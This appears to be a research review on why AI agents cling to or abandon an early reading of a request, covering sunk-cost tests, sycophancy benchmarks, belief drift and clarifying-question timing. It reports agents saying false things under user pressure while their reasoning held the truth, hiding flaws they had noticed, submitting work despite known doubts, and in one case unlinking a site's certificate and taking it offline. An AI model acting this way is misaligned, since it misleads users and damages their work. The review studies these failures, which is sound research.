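In Xiao and Yu's sunk-cost test, an agent had to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The agent could find the answer by tracing the curator through a series of documents. A separate trail, starting from the organising committee, led to the wrong organisation.

Before the agent began, the researchers filled its context with ten search steps along the wrong trail, presented as its own work. In comparison runs, they gave it ten steps of similar length about unrelated documents, or no earlier steps. The agent then had twelve tool calls of its own. The researchers counted it as having switched if any of its searches returned mostly documents from the correct trail.

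With no history, every agent switched. With the unrelated history, only Qwen3-Next switched less often, in 87% of its runs. After the dead-end history, seven of the nine models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often than after the unrelated one, Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5% of its runs, and MiniMax was unaffected. These two histories were matched in length, so the content of the earlier work made a difference, not just the amount of text.

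It is less clear that past effort was the reason. Unlike the unrelated history, the dead-end history pointed to a possible answer, so some agents may have continued because that line of search looked promising. Xiao and Yu described the same steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no clear difference in switching. If agents were reluctant to waste their own effort, they should have switched more readily when the steps were someone else's. Kumaran and colleagues did find such a difference for single answers, but a list of searches may not commit a model the way an answer does.

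Failed attempts could also make an agent worse at the task without making it more attached to its approach. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that leaving failed actions in an agent's context lowered its later success on household tasks by more than the added context length could explain. An agent might then continue with a failing approach because it has become less able to find a better one.

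### Costs described in a prompt

Tests that only describe a past investment often show no sunk cost effect. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B business scenarios about continuing a project with poor prospects, with or without a sentence about the money already spent. That sentence changed the model's choices by less than two percentage points in every condition, compared with about 35 points in studies of people.

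In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini play a finance executive. The model put $10 million into one of two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. On average, it gave the division it had first chosen $14.4 million if that division had done well and $4.7 million if it had done badly. It gave a failing division slightly more ($5.2 million) when someone else had made the first choice. By contrast, people in the original experiment persisted most with their own failed choices, a pattern known as escalation of commitment.

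The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. Copies that were equal partners escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. However, the table also lists these two rates as the average share of money given to the consumer division. If those shares were correct, the overall average would be about 0.73, but the table gives 0.487. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain until someone checks the data.

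o4-mini also favoured a failing division when put under heavy personal pressure. Barkett and colleagues told it that it had championed the division for over two decades, that its stock options depended on the division, and that it was going through a divorce and paying a child's college tuition. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. This may not be a sunk cost effect, because someone in that position would have a financial reason to support the division regardless of past spending. The experiment also had no matching version without the pressure, so it can't show which detail mattered.

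### Work the agent has done itself

An agent can ignore a past investment described in a prompt much more easily than work it has done itself. The prompt sums up the investment in a sentence and usually makes the poor prospects plain. The investment problem is also well known, so a model may have learned the textbook answer. In the revenue task, the agent's past work is dozens of tables that it may imitate or mistake for evidence, and it has to notice that its approach is failing without being told.

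Past work can also give an agent a good reason to continue. Suppose it has 15 actions left, needs 5 to finish the calendar report, and would need 20 to rebuild it using fiscal quarters. If it starts again, it will run out of actions before it can deliver anything. A fair test of sunk cost therefore has to leave the agent enough time to change course, as Xiao and Yu's twelve fresh calls were meant to do.

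Xiao and Yu also tried a version in which the agents did the work themselves. They arranged the results of an agent's first five searches to favour the dead end, then let later searches work normally. Opus 5 nearly always made a sixth search and found the correct trail in 85% of those runs. Haiku 4.5 made a sixth search in only 39% of its runs and found the trail in about half of those. Qwen3-Next made one in 12.5% of its runs, but nearly always found the trail when it did.

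These numbers are hard to interpret because many agents answered before they had a real chance to switch. Stopping early could mean that an agent was satisfied with the dead end, or just that it thought five searches were enough. There was also no comparison group that had made five ordinary searches first.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives clearer evidence that models persist in work they have done themselves. In one experiment, models pursued goals over many steps and could abandon one for another. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B both kept going after it would have been better to switch. GPT-5 persisted more than people did and completed fewer goals as a result. When it did switch, it picked the next goal as well as people did, so its difficulty was in giving up the old one. The experiment doesn't show why GPT-5 persisted, and either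 an unwillingness to waste effort or imitation of its own earlier moves could explain it.

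## Does sycophancy strengthen or weaken an early reading?

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy, can strengthen or weaken an agent's reading. Suppose the finance manager adds to the request, "I think the sales database already has the quarters set up, so just use those." The database uses calendar quarters, and a sycophantic agent may accept the suggestion and never open the handbook, which strengthens a wrong reading. Or suppose the agent has read the handbook and used fiscal quarters, and the manager replies, "These totals look wrong." A sycophantic agent may apologise and abandon its sound reading for calendar quarters, even though the totals look wrong because of a batch of late refunds.

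*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. This distinction matters even more for readings than for facts, because the manager is the authority on what the manager meant. An agent is right to switch readings when the manager says "I meant fiscal quarters." It is sycophantic if it switches because of a remark that is poor evidence of what the manager wanted, such as a guess about the database or a complaint about a total.

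### A confident suggestion

The best evidence that a user's suggestion can send an agent the wrong way comes from Google DeepMind. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each, worded as a confident opinion and not as an order. The rest of the request stayed the same, so the original solution was still correct. The table gives scores without and with the suggestion on three of the benchmarks:

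| Model | Customer service | Command-line tasks | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 → 53.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 90.0 → 75.5 |
| GPT 5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 80.5 → 64.0 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The table isn't a fair ranking of the models, though, because on the command-line tasks each Gemini model had to resist suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT had to resist suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

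In failed runs, the agents usually accepted the suggestion near the start, then worked in the wrong direction for about as many steps as they would have taken without it. Most often they accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. Some later described it as their own hypothesis, which could make the problem worse, because Kumaran and colleagues found that a model favours an answer it takes to be its own. Nobody has tested whether a model also favours a suggestion it has adopted in this way.

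In 23% to 34% of the customer-service conversations where a Gemini model's private reasoning identified the flaw, the model didn't tell the user about it. The simulated user would have dropped the suggestion at the first objection. Making the user insist on the suggestion added at most five percentage points to the loss, so most of the loss came from the first mention.

Wu and colleagues measured agents' behaviour, not their confidence, and the suggestions they tested were mostly about how to do a task rather than what the user wanted. Software agents had some protection because they could run tests, and they solved 50% to 61% of their tasks even when instructed to always follow the wrong suggestion. An agent that uses the wrong quarters in a revenue report has no failing test to alert it. A general warning about misleading suggestions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss on command-line tasks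 from 47% to 18%, but it didn't help that model with software fixes.

### What the agent knows about the user

A user's views can also reach the agent through a stored profile or old conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, and varied the text that came before each message. A one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 for GPT-4o Mini.

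By contrast, 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding conversation lowered the rate by 1.5 points. The same amount of conversation about a person's life and opinions raised it by about 2 points, even when the person was someone else. A long context alone therefore doesn't make a model more sycophantic. Thirty sales tables are more like the technical conversation than the personal one, so their length alone probably wouldn't make the revenue agent more likely to agree.

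Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations. They recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 people, averaging 90 queries each, then asked five models for advice on conflicts in which the person asking was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no context:

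| Model | Full conversation history | Short profile drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +4 | +16 |

GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The summary of the user had a larger effect than everything the user had said, but it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which probably explains part of the difference. Compaction could have a similar effect in an agent if it turned a manager's passing remark into a line in the summary such as "user prefers calendar quarters". *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests a related danger, in which an agent retrieves a user's old belief or decision from memory and applies it to a new task.

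### A user who keeps objecting

Sycophancy usually weakens a reading only when someone objects to it. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user argue with a model for up to 25 turns. Each of 100 questions rested on a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The user never conceded and made a new argument each turn. *SPINE* counted a model as having collapsed if it asserted the false belief as its own view.

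| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

(These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position in its first reply.)

The totals can only rise, because each conversation ended at the first collapse, so they don't show that a model becomes easier to sway as a conversation goes on. In 27% of the conversations where GPT-5.6 Terra hadn't collapsed by the end of turn 5, it collapsed in turns 6 to 10. In each later block of five turns, it collapsed in only 11% to 17% of the remaining conversations. The questions left by then may have been the ones it was best at answering.

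A model may also collapse without changing its mind. Where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of collapses. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left it out. An agent could similarly switch to calendar quarters in its report while still thinking that fiscal quarters were more likely.

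Few managers would argue 25 times, and this simulated user was unusually persuasive. DeepSeek collapsed on 50% of questions by turn 5 with this user, but on only 20% with scripted challenges from an older five-turn test, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025).

Working agents can give in to much less pressure. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 365 tasks in which the work was already correct and a later message blamed it for another problem. The files supported the work but couldn't settle whether it had caused that problem, so the agent should have left the work alone and asked for more evidence. Instead, agents damaged it in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 48% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website had no replacement for its security certificate, then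 unlinked the certificate anyway, which took the secure version of the site offline.

Agents used evidence to resist the accusation 7 percentage points less often when they had just done and checked the work themselves than when they had inherited it, though the average damage was about a point lower. This doesn't fit the idea that doing the work makes agents more attached to it, which should have led them to defend their own work better. The two sets of tasks were different, so this isn't a clean test of attachment. But it suggests that an agent can do a lot of work on a reading and still drop it at the first complaint, much as GPT-4o kept its visible answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment until an adviser disagreed.

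Mao and colleagues also tried telling agents to present new, checkable evidence from the workspace before reversing any verified work. Across two models, this cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. But the same rule could keep an agent from correcting a misread request. If the user says "I meant fiscal quarters," that is decisive, but the agent can't check it against its files. The rule would need an exception for what users say about their own intentions.

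In a long unattended run, the manager says nothing between the request and the finished report. No objection can make the agent drop the calendar reading, while any suggestion in the original wording can keep influencing it. So sycophancy in such runs should mostly strengthen an early reading, though this is an inference, because none of these experiments compared attended and unattended runs. The exception is when an agent working alone finds an accusation in its project files. Mao and colleagues put some of their false accusations there, and agents accepted these and damaged the work in 40% of runs.

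### When the context does the arguing

Text can change a model's position even when there is no user to please. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (November 2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task that filled their context, and asked again. They measured stated belief by having models choose between two opposing statements, and behaviour by having them choose an action or tool that implied a view. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

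In one kind of task, another model set out to change the first model's position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, either by debating it or by using a set persuasion technique for up to ten rounds. In the other, nobody was trying to persuade the model. It read long political texts or did its own online research, and the questions were about issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second:

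| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

Behaviour followed stated belief only loosely. When another model argued with them, GPT-5 changed what it said more often than what it did, while Claude more often changed what it did. Stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds of persuasion and then levelled off, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Asking an agent at step 5 and step 30 what it thinks the manager meant could therefore miss a change in how it acts.

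The smaller shifts are harder to interpret. The main results compare answers before and after a task, with no control in which the model reads neutral text of the same length. Some answers may therefore have changed by chance, and some changes may have been reasonable responses to good arguments. But hiding the sentences most relevant to each question didn't consistently reduce the effect of reading, which suggests that a text's general slant can matter as well as its specific claims.

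These models mostly moved away from their first position because the context contained arguments against it. That is the opposite of entrenchment, and it suggests that the content of the context matters more than the amount. In the revenue task, most of the context is the agent's own tables, which all use calendar quarters but contain no arguments for them. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether text of that kind has the same effect.

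### How much is "looks good" worth?

A check-in lets the user correct a misreading, but the agent may give the user's approval too much weight. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how carefully people check an assistant's work. They had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered. Some answers broke a requirement in the person's instructions.

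| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the assistant's answers, both right and wrong. They were also more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those answers compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They may have assumed the assistant understood the parts it had asked about.

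These figures give a rough idea of how much an approval should count. Suppose the revenue agent gives its calendar reading a probability of 0.6, and the manager approves right and wrong work as often as the people who had answered questions. After an approval, the probability should be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.76}{0.6 \times 0.76 + 0.4 \times 0.52} \approx 0.69$$

An agent that took "looks good" as proof that it was right would be far too confident. The calculation is only an illustration, because Zheng and colleagues tested single answers that broke requirements, not long runs in which an agent had misread the request.

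The wording of a check-in probably matters too. A busy manager might just say yes to "I've used standard calendar quarters, which should match your other reports. OK to continue?" but couldn't answer "What date does your fiscal year start?" just by agreeing. This is also an inference, since Zheng and colleagues didn't test leading questions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) covers leading questions that users ask models, but in a check-in the model would be leading the user.

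A check-in can also lead a model to abandon a correct reading. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six older models on whether hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when told they were wrong. Most of the changes after they were told they were wrong were from right to wrong, but the size of the harm is unclear because the reported changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the paper reports a drop of only 6.

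Asking for the start date of the fiscal year at any point in the run should also reduce this risk, because the agent can use an answer such as "1 February" to work out which months to group. If it asked for general approval instead, it might get the reply "Hmm, the first quarter seems low", which could lead it to abandon the right quarters.

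## When does a question to the user still help?

If the revenue agent asks when the company's fiscal year starts, the answer will settle how it should read the task, but a late answer may still leave errors in the report. At step 2 the agent only has to write a different query, whereas by step 28 it has to work out which tables the answer affects, rebuild them and rewrite the summary, and it may do only part of this.

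Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly a user's answer becomes less useful as an agent works. They took 84 tasks from the set built by Pu and colleagues, each missing a detail, and gave agents the detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run. It arrived as an ordinary message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask for it, so the results show how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not an agent would have asked. For comparison, agents also did each task in separate runs with the full request from the start and without ever getting the detail.

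Of the 84 tasks, 36 came from MCP-Atlas, where agents look things up and process data with various software tools, 30 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three sets, while DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas. An agent had three attempts at each task under each condition and passed if at least one succeeded. Gulati and colleagues measured only the agents' behaviour, not how sure they were of their reading.

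They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits more work to a guess, and they wrote this as an upper limit:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

V(t) is how much the missing detail improves the result if it arrives at time t, and C(t) is the share of work already committed. Suppose the full request would raise the revenue agent's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and the agent has committed 30% of its work to calendar quarters. The user's answer can raise that chance by at most 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. The gain may be smaller, because the agent must also fit the new information to the old work. Gulati and colleagues define C as the share of the actions *so far* that depend on the missing detail. By that definition, an agent whose first query used calendar quarters would already be fully committed, so the limit makes more sense if C is a share of the whole task.

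The clearest results come from the MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing goal, where the agent didn't know exactly what it should produce. The success rate was 0.80 with the full request and 0.40 with the detail missing.

| When the detail arrived | Success rate | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 95% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.39 | None |
| 90% | 0.39 | None |

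At 30%, for example, the answer recovered (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or a quarter of the gap.

Agents given the full request needed only 6 to 20 actions for these tasks, so the 10% point came at the first or second action and the 30% point no later than the sixth. A delay of a few actions lost most of the benefit. It's unclear whether the percentages apply to longer runs. In a run of 300 actions, the 10% point would come at action 30, by which time the revenue agent would have finished its report.

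The sample was also small, with 18 pairs of a task and a model. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means that 9 pairs passed instead of 14.

### Missing inputs and constraints

Gulati and colleagues also removed inputs, such as which database to use, and constraints, such as a date range or a threshold. These are the success rates on two of the benchmarks:

| When the detail arrived | MCP-Atlas, input | MCP-Atlas, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
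|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Number of task and model pairs | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 31 |

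The MCP-Atlas figures from Gulati and colleagues don't support their conclusion that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a run, much longer than information about goals. An answer about inputs at 30% or 50% recovered only an eighth of the gap [(0.36 − 0.33) / (0.57 − 0.33)], less than an answer about goals did at 30%. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about inputs and goals both kept most of their value to the halfway point. The kind of task seems to affect how long an answer stays useful at least as much as the kind of information does.

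The MCP-Atlas constraint tasks can't show whether the timing of an answer matters, because agents did no better on them with the full request. TheAgentCompany isn't much more informative. Agents passed at most 29% of its tasks even with full information, so a late answer could make little difference.

On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying the missing detail even 90% of the way through the run raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 for goals, from 0.63 to 0.75 for inputs and from 0.56 to 0.68 for constraints. These results contradict the abstract's stronger claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The best support for that claim is the MCP-Atlas result for inputs, where success was 0.25 with an answer at 90% and 0.33 without one, a difference of about two pairs.

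However, the late SWE-Bench Pro results probably look somewhat better than they should. Some of those tasks took only one action when the agent had the full request, so all five messages arrived at that action and the "90%" answer wasn't late.

The start of the fiscal year would count as either a constraint or context, the study's term for background knowledge such as company jargon. Context had the least data, with 5 pairs on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro, so we can't tell from these results when the revenue agent should ask its question.

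### Too late to undo, or unwilling to revise?

A late answer from the user can fail to help for two reasons. The agent may have done something it can't undo, such as emailing the report to the board. Or it may still be able to redo the work but not do so, because of contextual inertia or because it has become too sure of its first reading. Asking earlier would help in both cases, but in the second, clearing the agent's context might also work.

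Gulati and colleagues assume in their proposed limit that agents can't rebuild work they have already committed. But the agents' success rates would fall in the same way if they could have rebuilt everything and didn't, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

One of their examples looks more like unwillingness to change course. The user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", which meant CSV. Without further information, all three models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five actions. By 90% of the way through, all three had completed the task in the wrong format. Converting a finished JSON file to CSV is a small job, so the mistake was still reversible.

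The share of wasted actions supports the same conclusion. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of an agent's actions before the message had no counterpart in a run with the full request. On MCP-Atlas it was 38% at the first point and 40% at the second. In a task of 12 actions, that is roughly one wasted action by the 30% point. One wasted action seems too little to explain why an answer about the goal had lost three quarters of its value by then, unless the early work also influenced what the agent did next. This evidence is only suggestive, because the waste figures combine all kinds of missing detail.

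Irreversible actions also seem to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these judgments from individual calls, so the figure is rough. One irreversible action can also matter more than the hundred before it, for example if the agent sends the wrong figures to investors.

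Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the late answer to both the original agent and a fresh copy. The copy would have the same files and the complete request, but none of the earlier conversation. Both would have enough actions left to redo everything. If only the copy succeeded, the conversation history would be the cause of the original agent's failure. If both failed on tasks they could normally do, the earlier work had probably done lasting damage.

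Gulati and colleagues argue that the effect of timing depends mainly on the tasks, because models' results on TheAgentCompany agreed closely (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87). But they correlated success rates, which would agree anyway if the same tasks were hard for all the models. A model trained to revise more readily might still benefit much more from a late answer.

### How often agents ask

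In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions and ran 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and its first question came halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The prompt warned the models that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it. Their questions therefore weren't entirely their own initiative, and Gemini's lack of questions is more striking. GPT-5.2 asked, "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?", which is almost exactly the question the revenue agent needs to ask. But asking more often didn't lead to more success. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

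These rates depend heavily on the setup. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, which Pu and colleagues also used, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, but Sonnet asked in only 11% and Gemini in none. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could cause more trouble than a missing detail. Agents sometimes noticed when a file name was missing, but when the request said "the file", they tended to pick one confidently. "Revenue by quarter" has the same problem, because it reads like a complete instruction.

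Questions helped a good deal when agents asked them. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47% of the incomplete tasks without questions and 78% with them, compared with 100% of the original tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 69% to 91% with questions.

Each question also interrupts the user, and the work may have to wait for a reply. Users may lose trust in an agent that asks too much. To test whether agents take these drawbacks into account, Pu and colleagues varied only a note about how busy the user was. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas 300 times with each note. Without questions, its average score for partial progress on MCP-Atlas was 39.3.

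| What the note said about the user | Questions asked | Points gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |

With the busy user, Sonnet asked less than half as many questions as with the waiting user but still got about two thirds of the gain, so it could to some extent pick out the more useful questions. With no note, it asked 30% fewer questions than with the waiting user and scored only 2.3 points lower, so many of the extra questions added little.

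Pu and colleagues also used a model to identify what was wrong with the agents' questions. The most common fault was poor quality, usually because the agent packed several questions into one. The model found bad timing in no more than 4% of the runs with questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gulati and colleagues, because the analysis left out runs in which the agent should have asked but never did, and it couldn't show how a run would have gone if the same question had come earlier.

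Anthropic looked at 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 13% of cases it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

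Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. A turn typically lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is often close by and a question causes little delay. A question could delay an agent that works alone overnight for much longer.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It advises against rules that would make users approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Experienced users let Claude Code run without such approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often.

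### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent may not know what to ask before it starts, even if the timing results might suggest asking everything then. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 database and software tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, each with three to five gaps that mostly come to light during the work. For example, a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database that doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask questions at any time, but it gets a useful reply only if its question is about one of the gaps.

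Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request. This is the best evidence against relying on a single opening question, though Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that would be hard to see at the start, and the gaps in everyday requests are probably more obvious.

The models did badly even when they could explore. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

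| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The test is unforgiving, because a single missed gap is enough to fail a task. If Opus 4.6 has a 61% chance of finding each gap and a task has 3.8 of them, which is the average, it will find them all in about 15% of attempts. It will do so at least once in three attempts about 39% of the time, which is almost exactly its score on the database tasks. (This treats the gaps and attempts as independent, which they probably aren't.)

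The models failed for different reasons, only some of which involve too much certainty. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and carried on with wrong beliefs. Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45% of the failures that a judge model attributed to poor alignment with the task, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. An agent like that needs to act on the doubt it already has.

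Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If a question has a probability p of being useful, its expected reward is

$$0.3p - 0.1(1 - p) = 0.4p - 0.1$$

which is positive when p is above 0.25. There was also a reward at the end for the share of gaps the model had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and practice on databases carried over to software and the other way round. But the reward for a question was the same at the first step as at the last, so the model had little direct incentive to ask early.

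Newer models still have trouble with incomplete requests. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested nine leading models on real freelance software jobs and found that clarification closed only part of the performance gap between incomplete and complete specifications. It also asked the models about individual requirements, separately from the coding, and their answers didn't always match their code. So the revenue agent might correctly say that the fiscal year starts in February and still deliver a report by calendar quarter.

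### Asking when in doubt

An agent could also ask whenever its uncertainty about the request is high enough. Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks. The models asked when they rated their uncertainty at 0.5 or higher. Half of the tasks had a detail removed, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put an object, and the agent got the complete request if it asked.

Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines precision (the share of an agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests) with recall (the share of incomplete requests it asked about):

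$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The trigger's average F1 was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. This was better than asking the agent for a single confidence figure, by 73% on household tasks. However, an agent that asked a question on every task would have an F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. On household tasks the trigger was hardly better than that, and on shopping it was worse. It did spare the user some needless questions, which F1 gives little weight to.

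The right threshold also depends on the model. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked the user a question on 48% of the incomplete requests with a threshold of 0.5 and 4% with a threshold of 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2 did so on more than 90% with either threshold. Adding the uncertainty report may also have slightly distracted the agents from the task. Across all of Matsnev's tests, average success was 28.6% with the simple confidence report and 27.0% with the new design.

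In a long run, the bigger problem is that the trigger depends on the agent's own doubt. If the revenue agent's tables make it more certain that the manager meant calendar quarters, its uncertainty may drop below the threshold and it will never ask. Stated confidence is also a poor guide to success in the middle of a run. Such a trigger should therefore work best near the start, before the agent has done much work based on its reading, but Matsnev didn't test that.

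### Scheduled check-ins

A scheduled check-in doesn't depend on the agent's doubt. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested such check-ins with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. In some trials people checked the work only at the end, and in others they also checked it at set points along the way. The researchers chose those points by weighing the time a check takes against the time it would take to find a mistake later and redo the work.

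Check-ins reduced the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%. Almost all of the benefit came from early mistakes:

| Where the mistake happened | Effect of check-ins on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

People also seemed to like the check-ins along the way. In a survey afterwards, 81% preferred them to a single check at the end, and 77% disagreed that they had disrupted the task. Each check took 38% less time on average because there was less new work to look at.

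Misreading a request is a mistake at the first step, but these results make only a limited case for using check-ins to catch it. The mistakes in this experiment were slips, such as fetching a tomato instead of an onion. The participants knew what the agent was supposed to do and could see that it had done something else. A misreading can be much harder to spot. The tables look right, the totals add up, and the manager may not think about which months "Q1" covers. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions still accepted about half of its wrong answers.

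If the user misses a problem at a check-in, the check-in could even make things worse. Zhou and colleagues assume that once the user has approved the current step, everything before it is correct. If the manager glances at the first table and approves it, an agent that makes the same assumption has no reason to reconsider the quarters.

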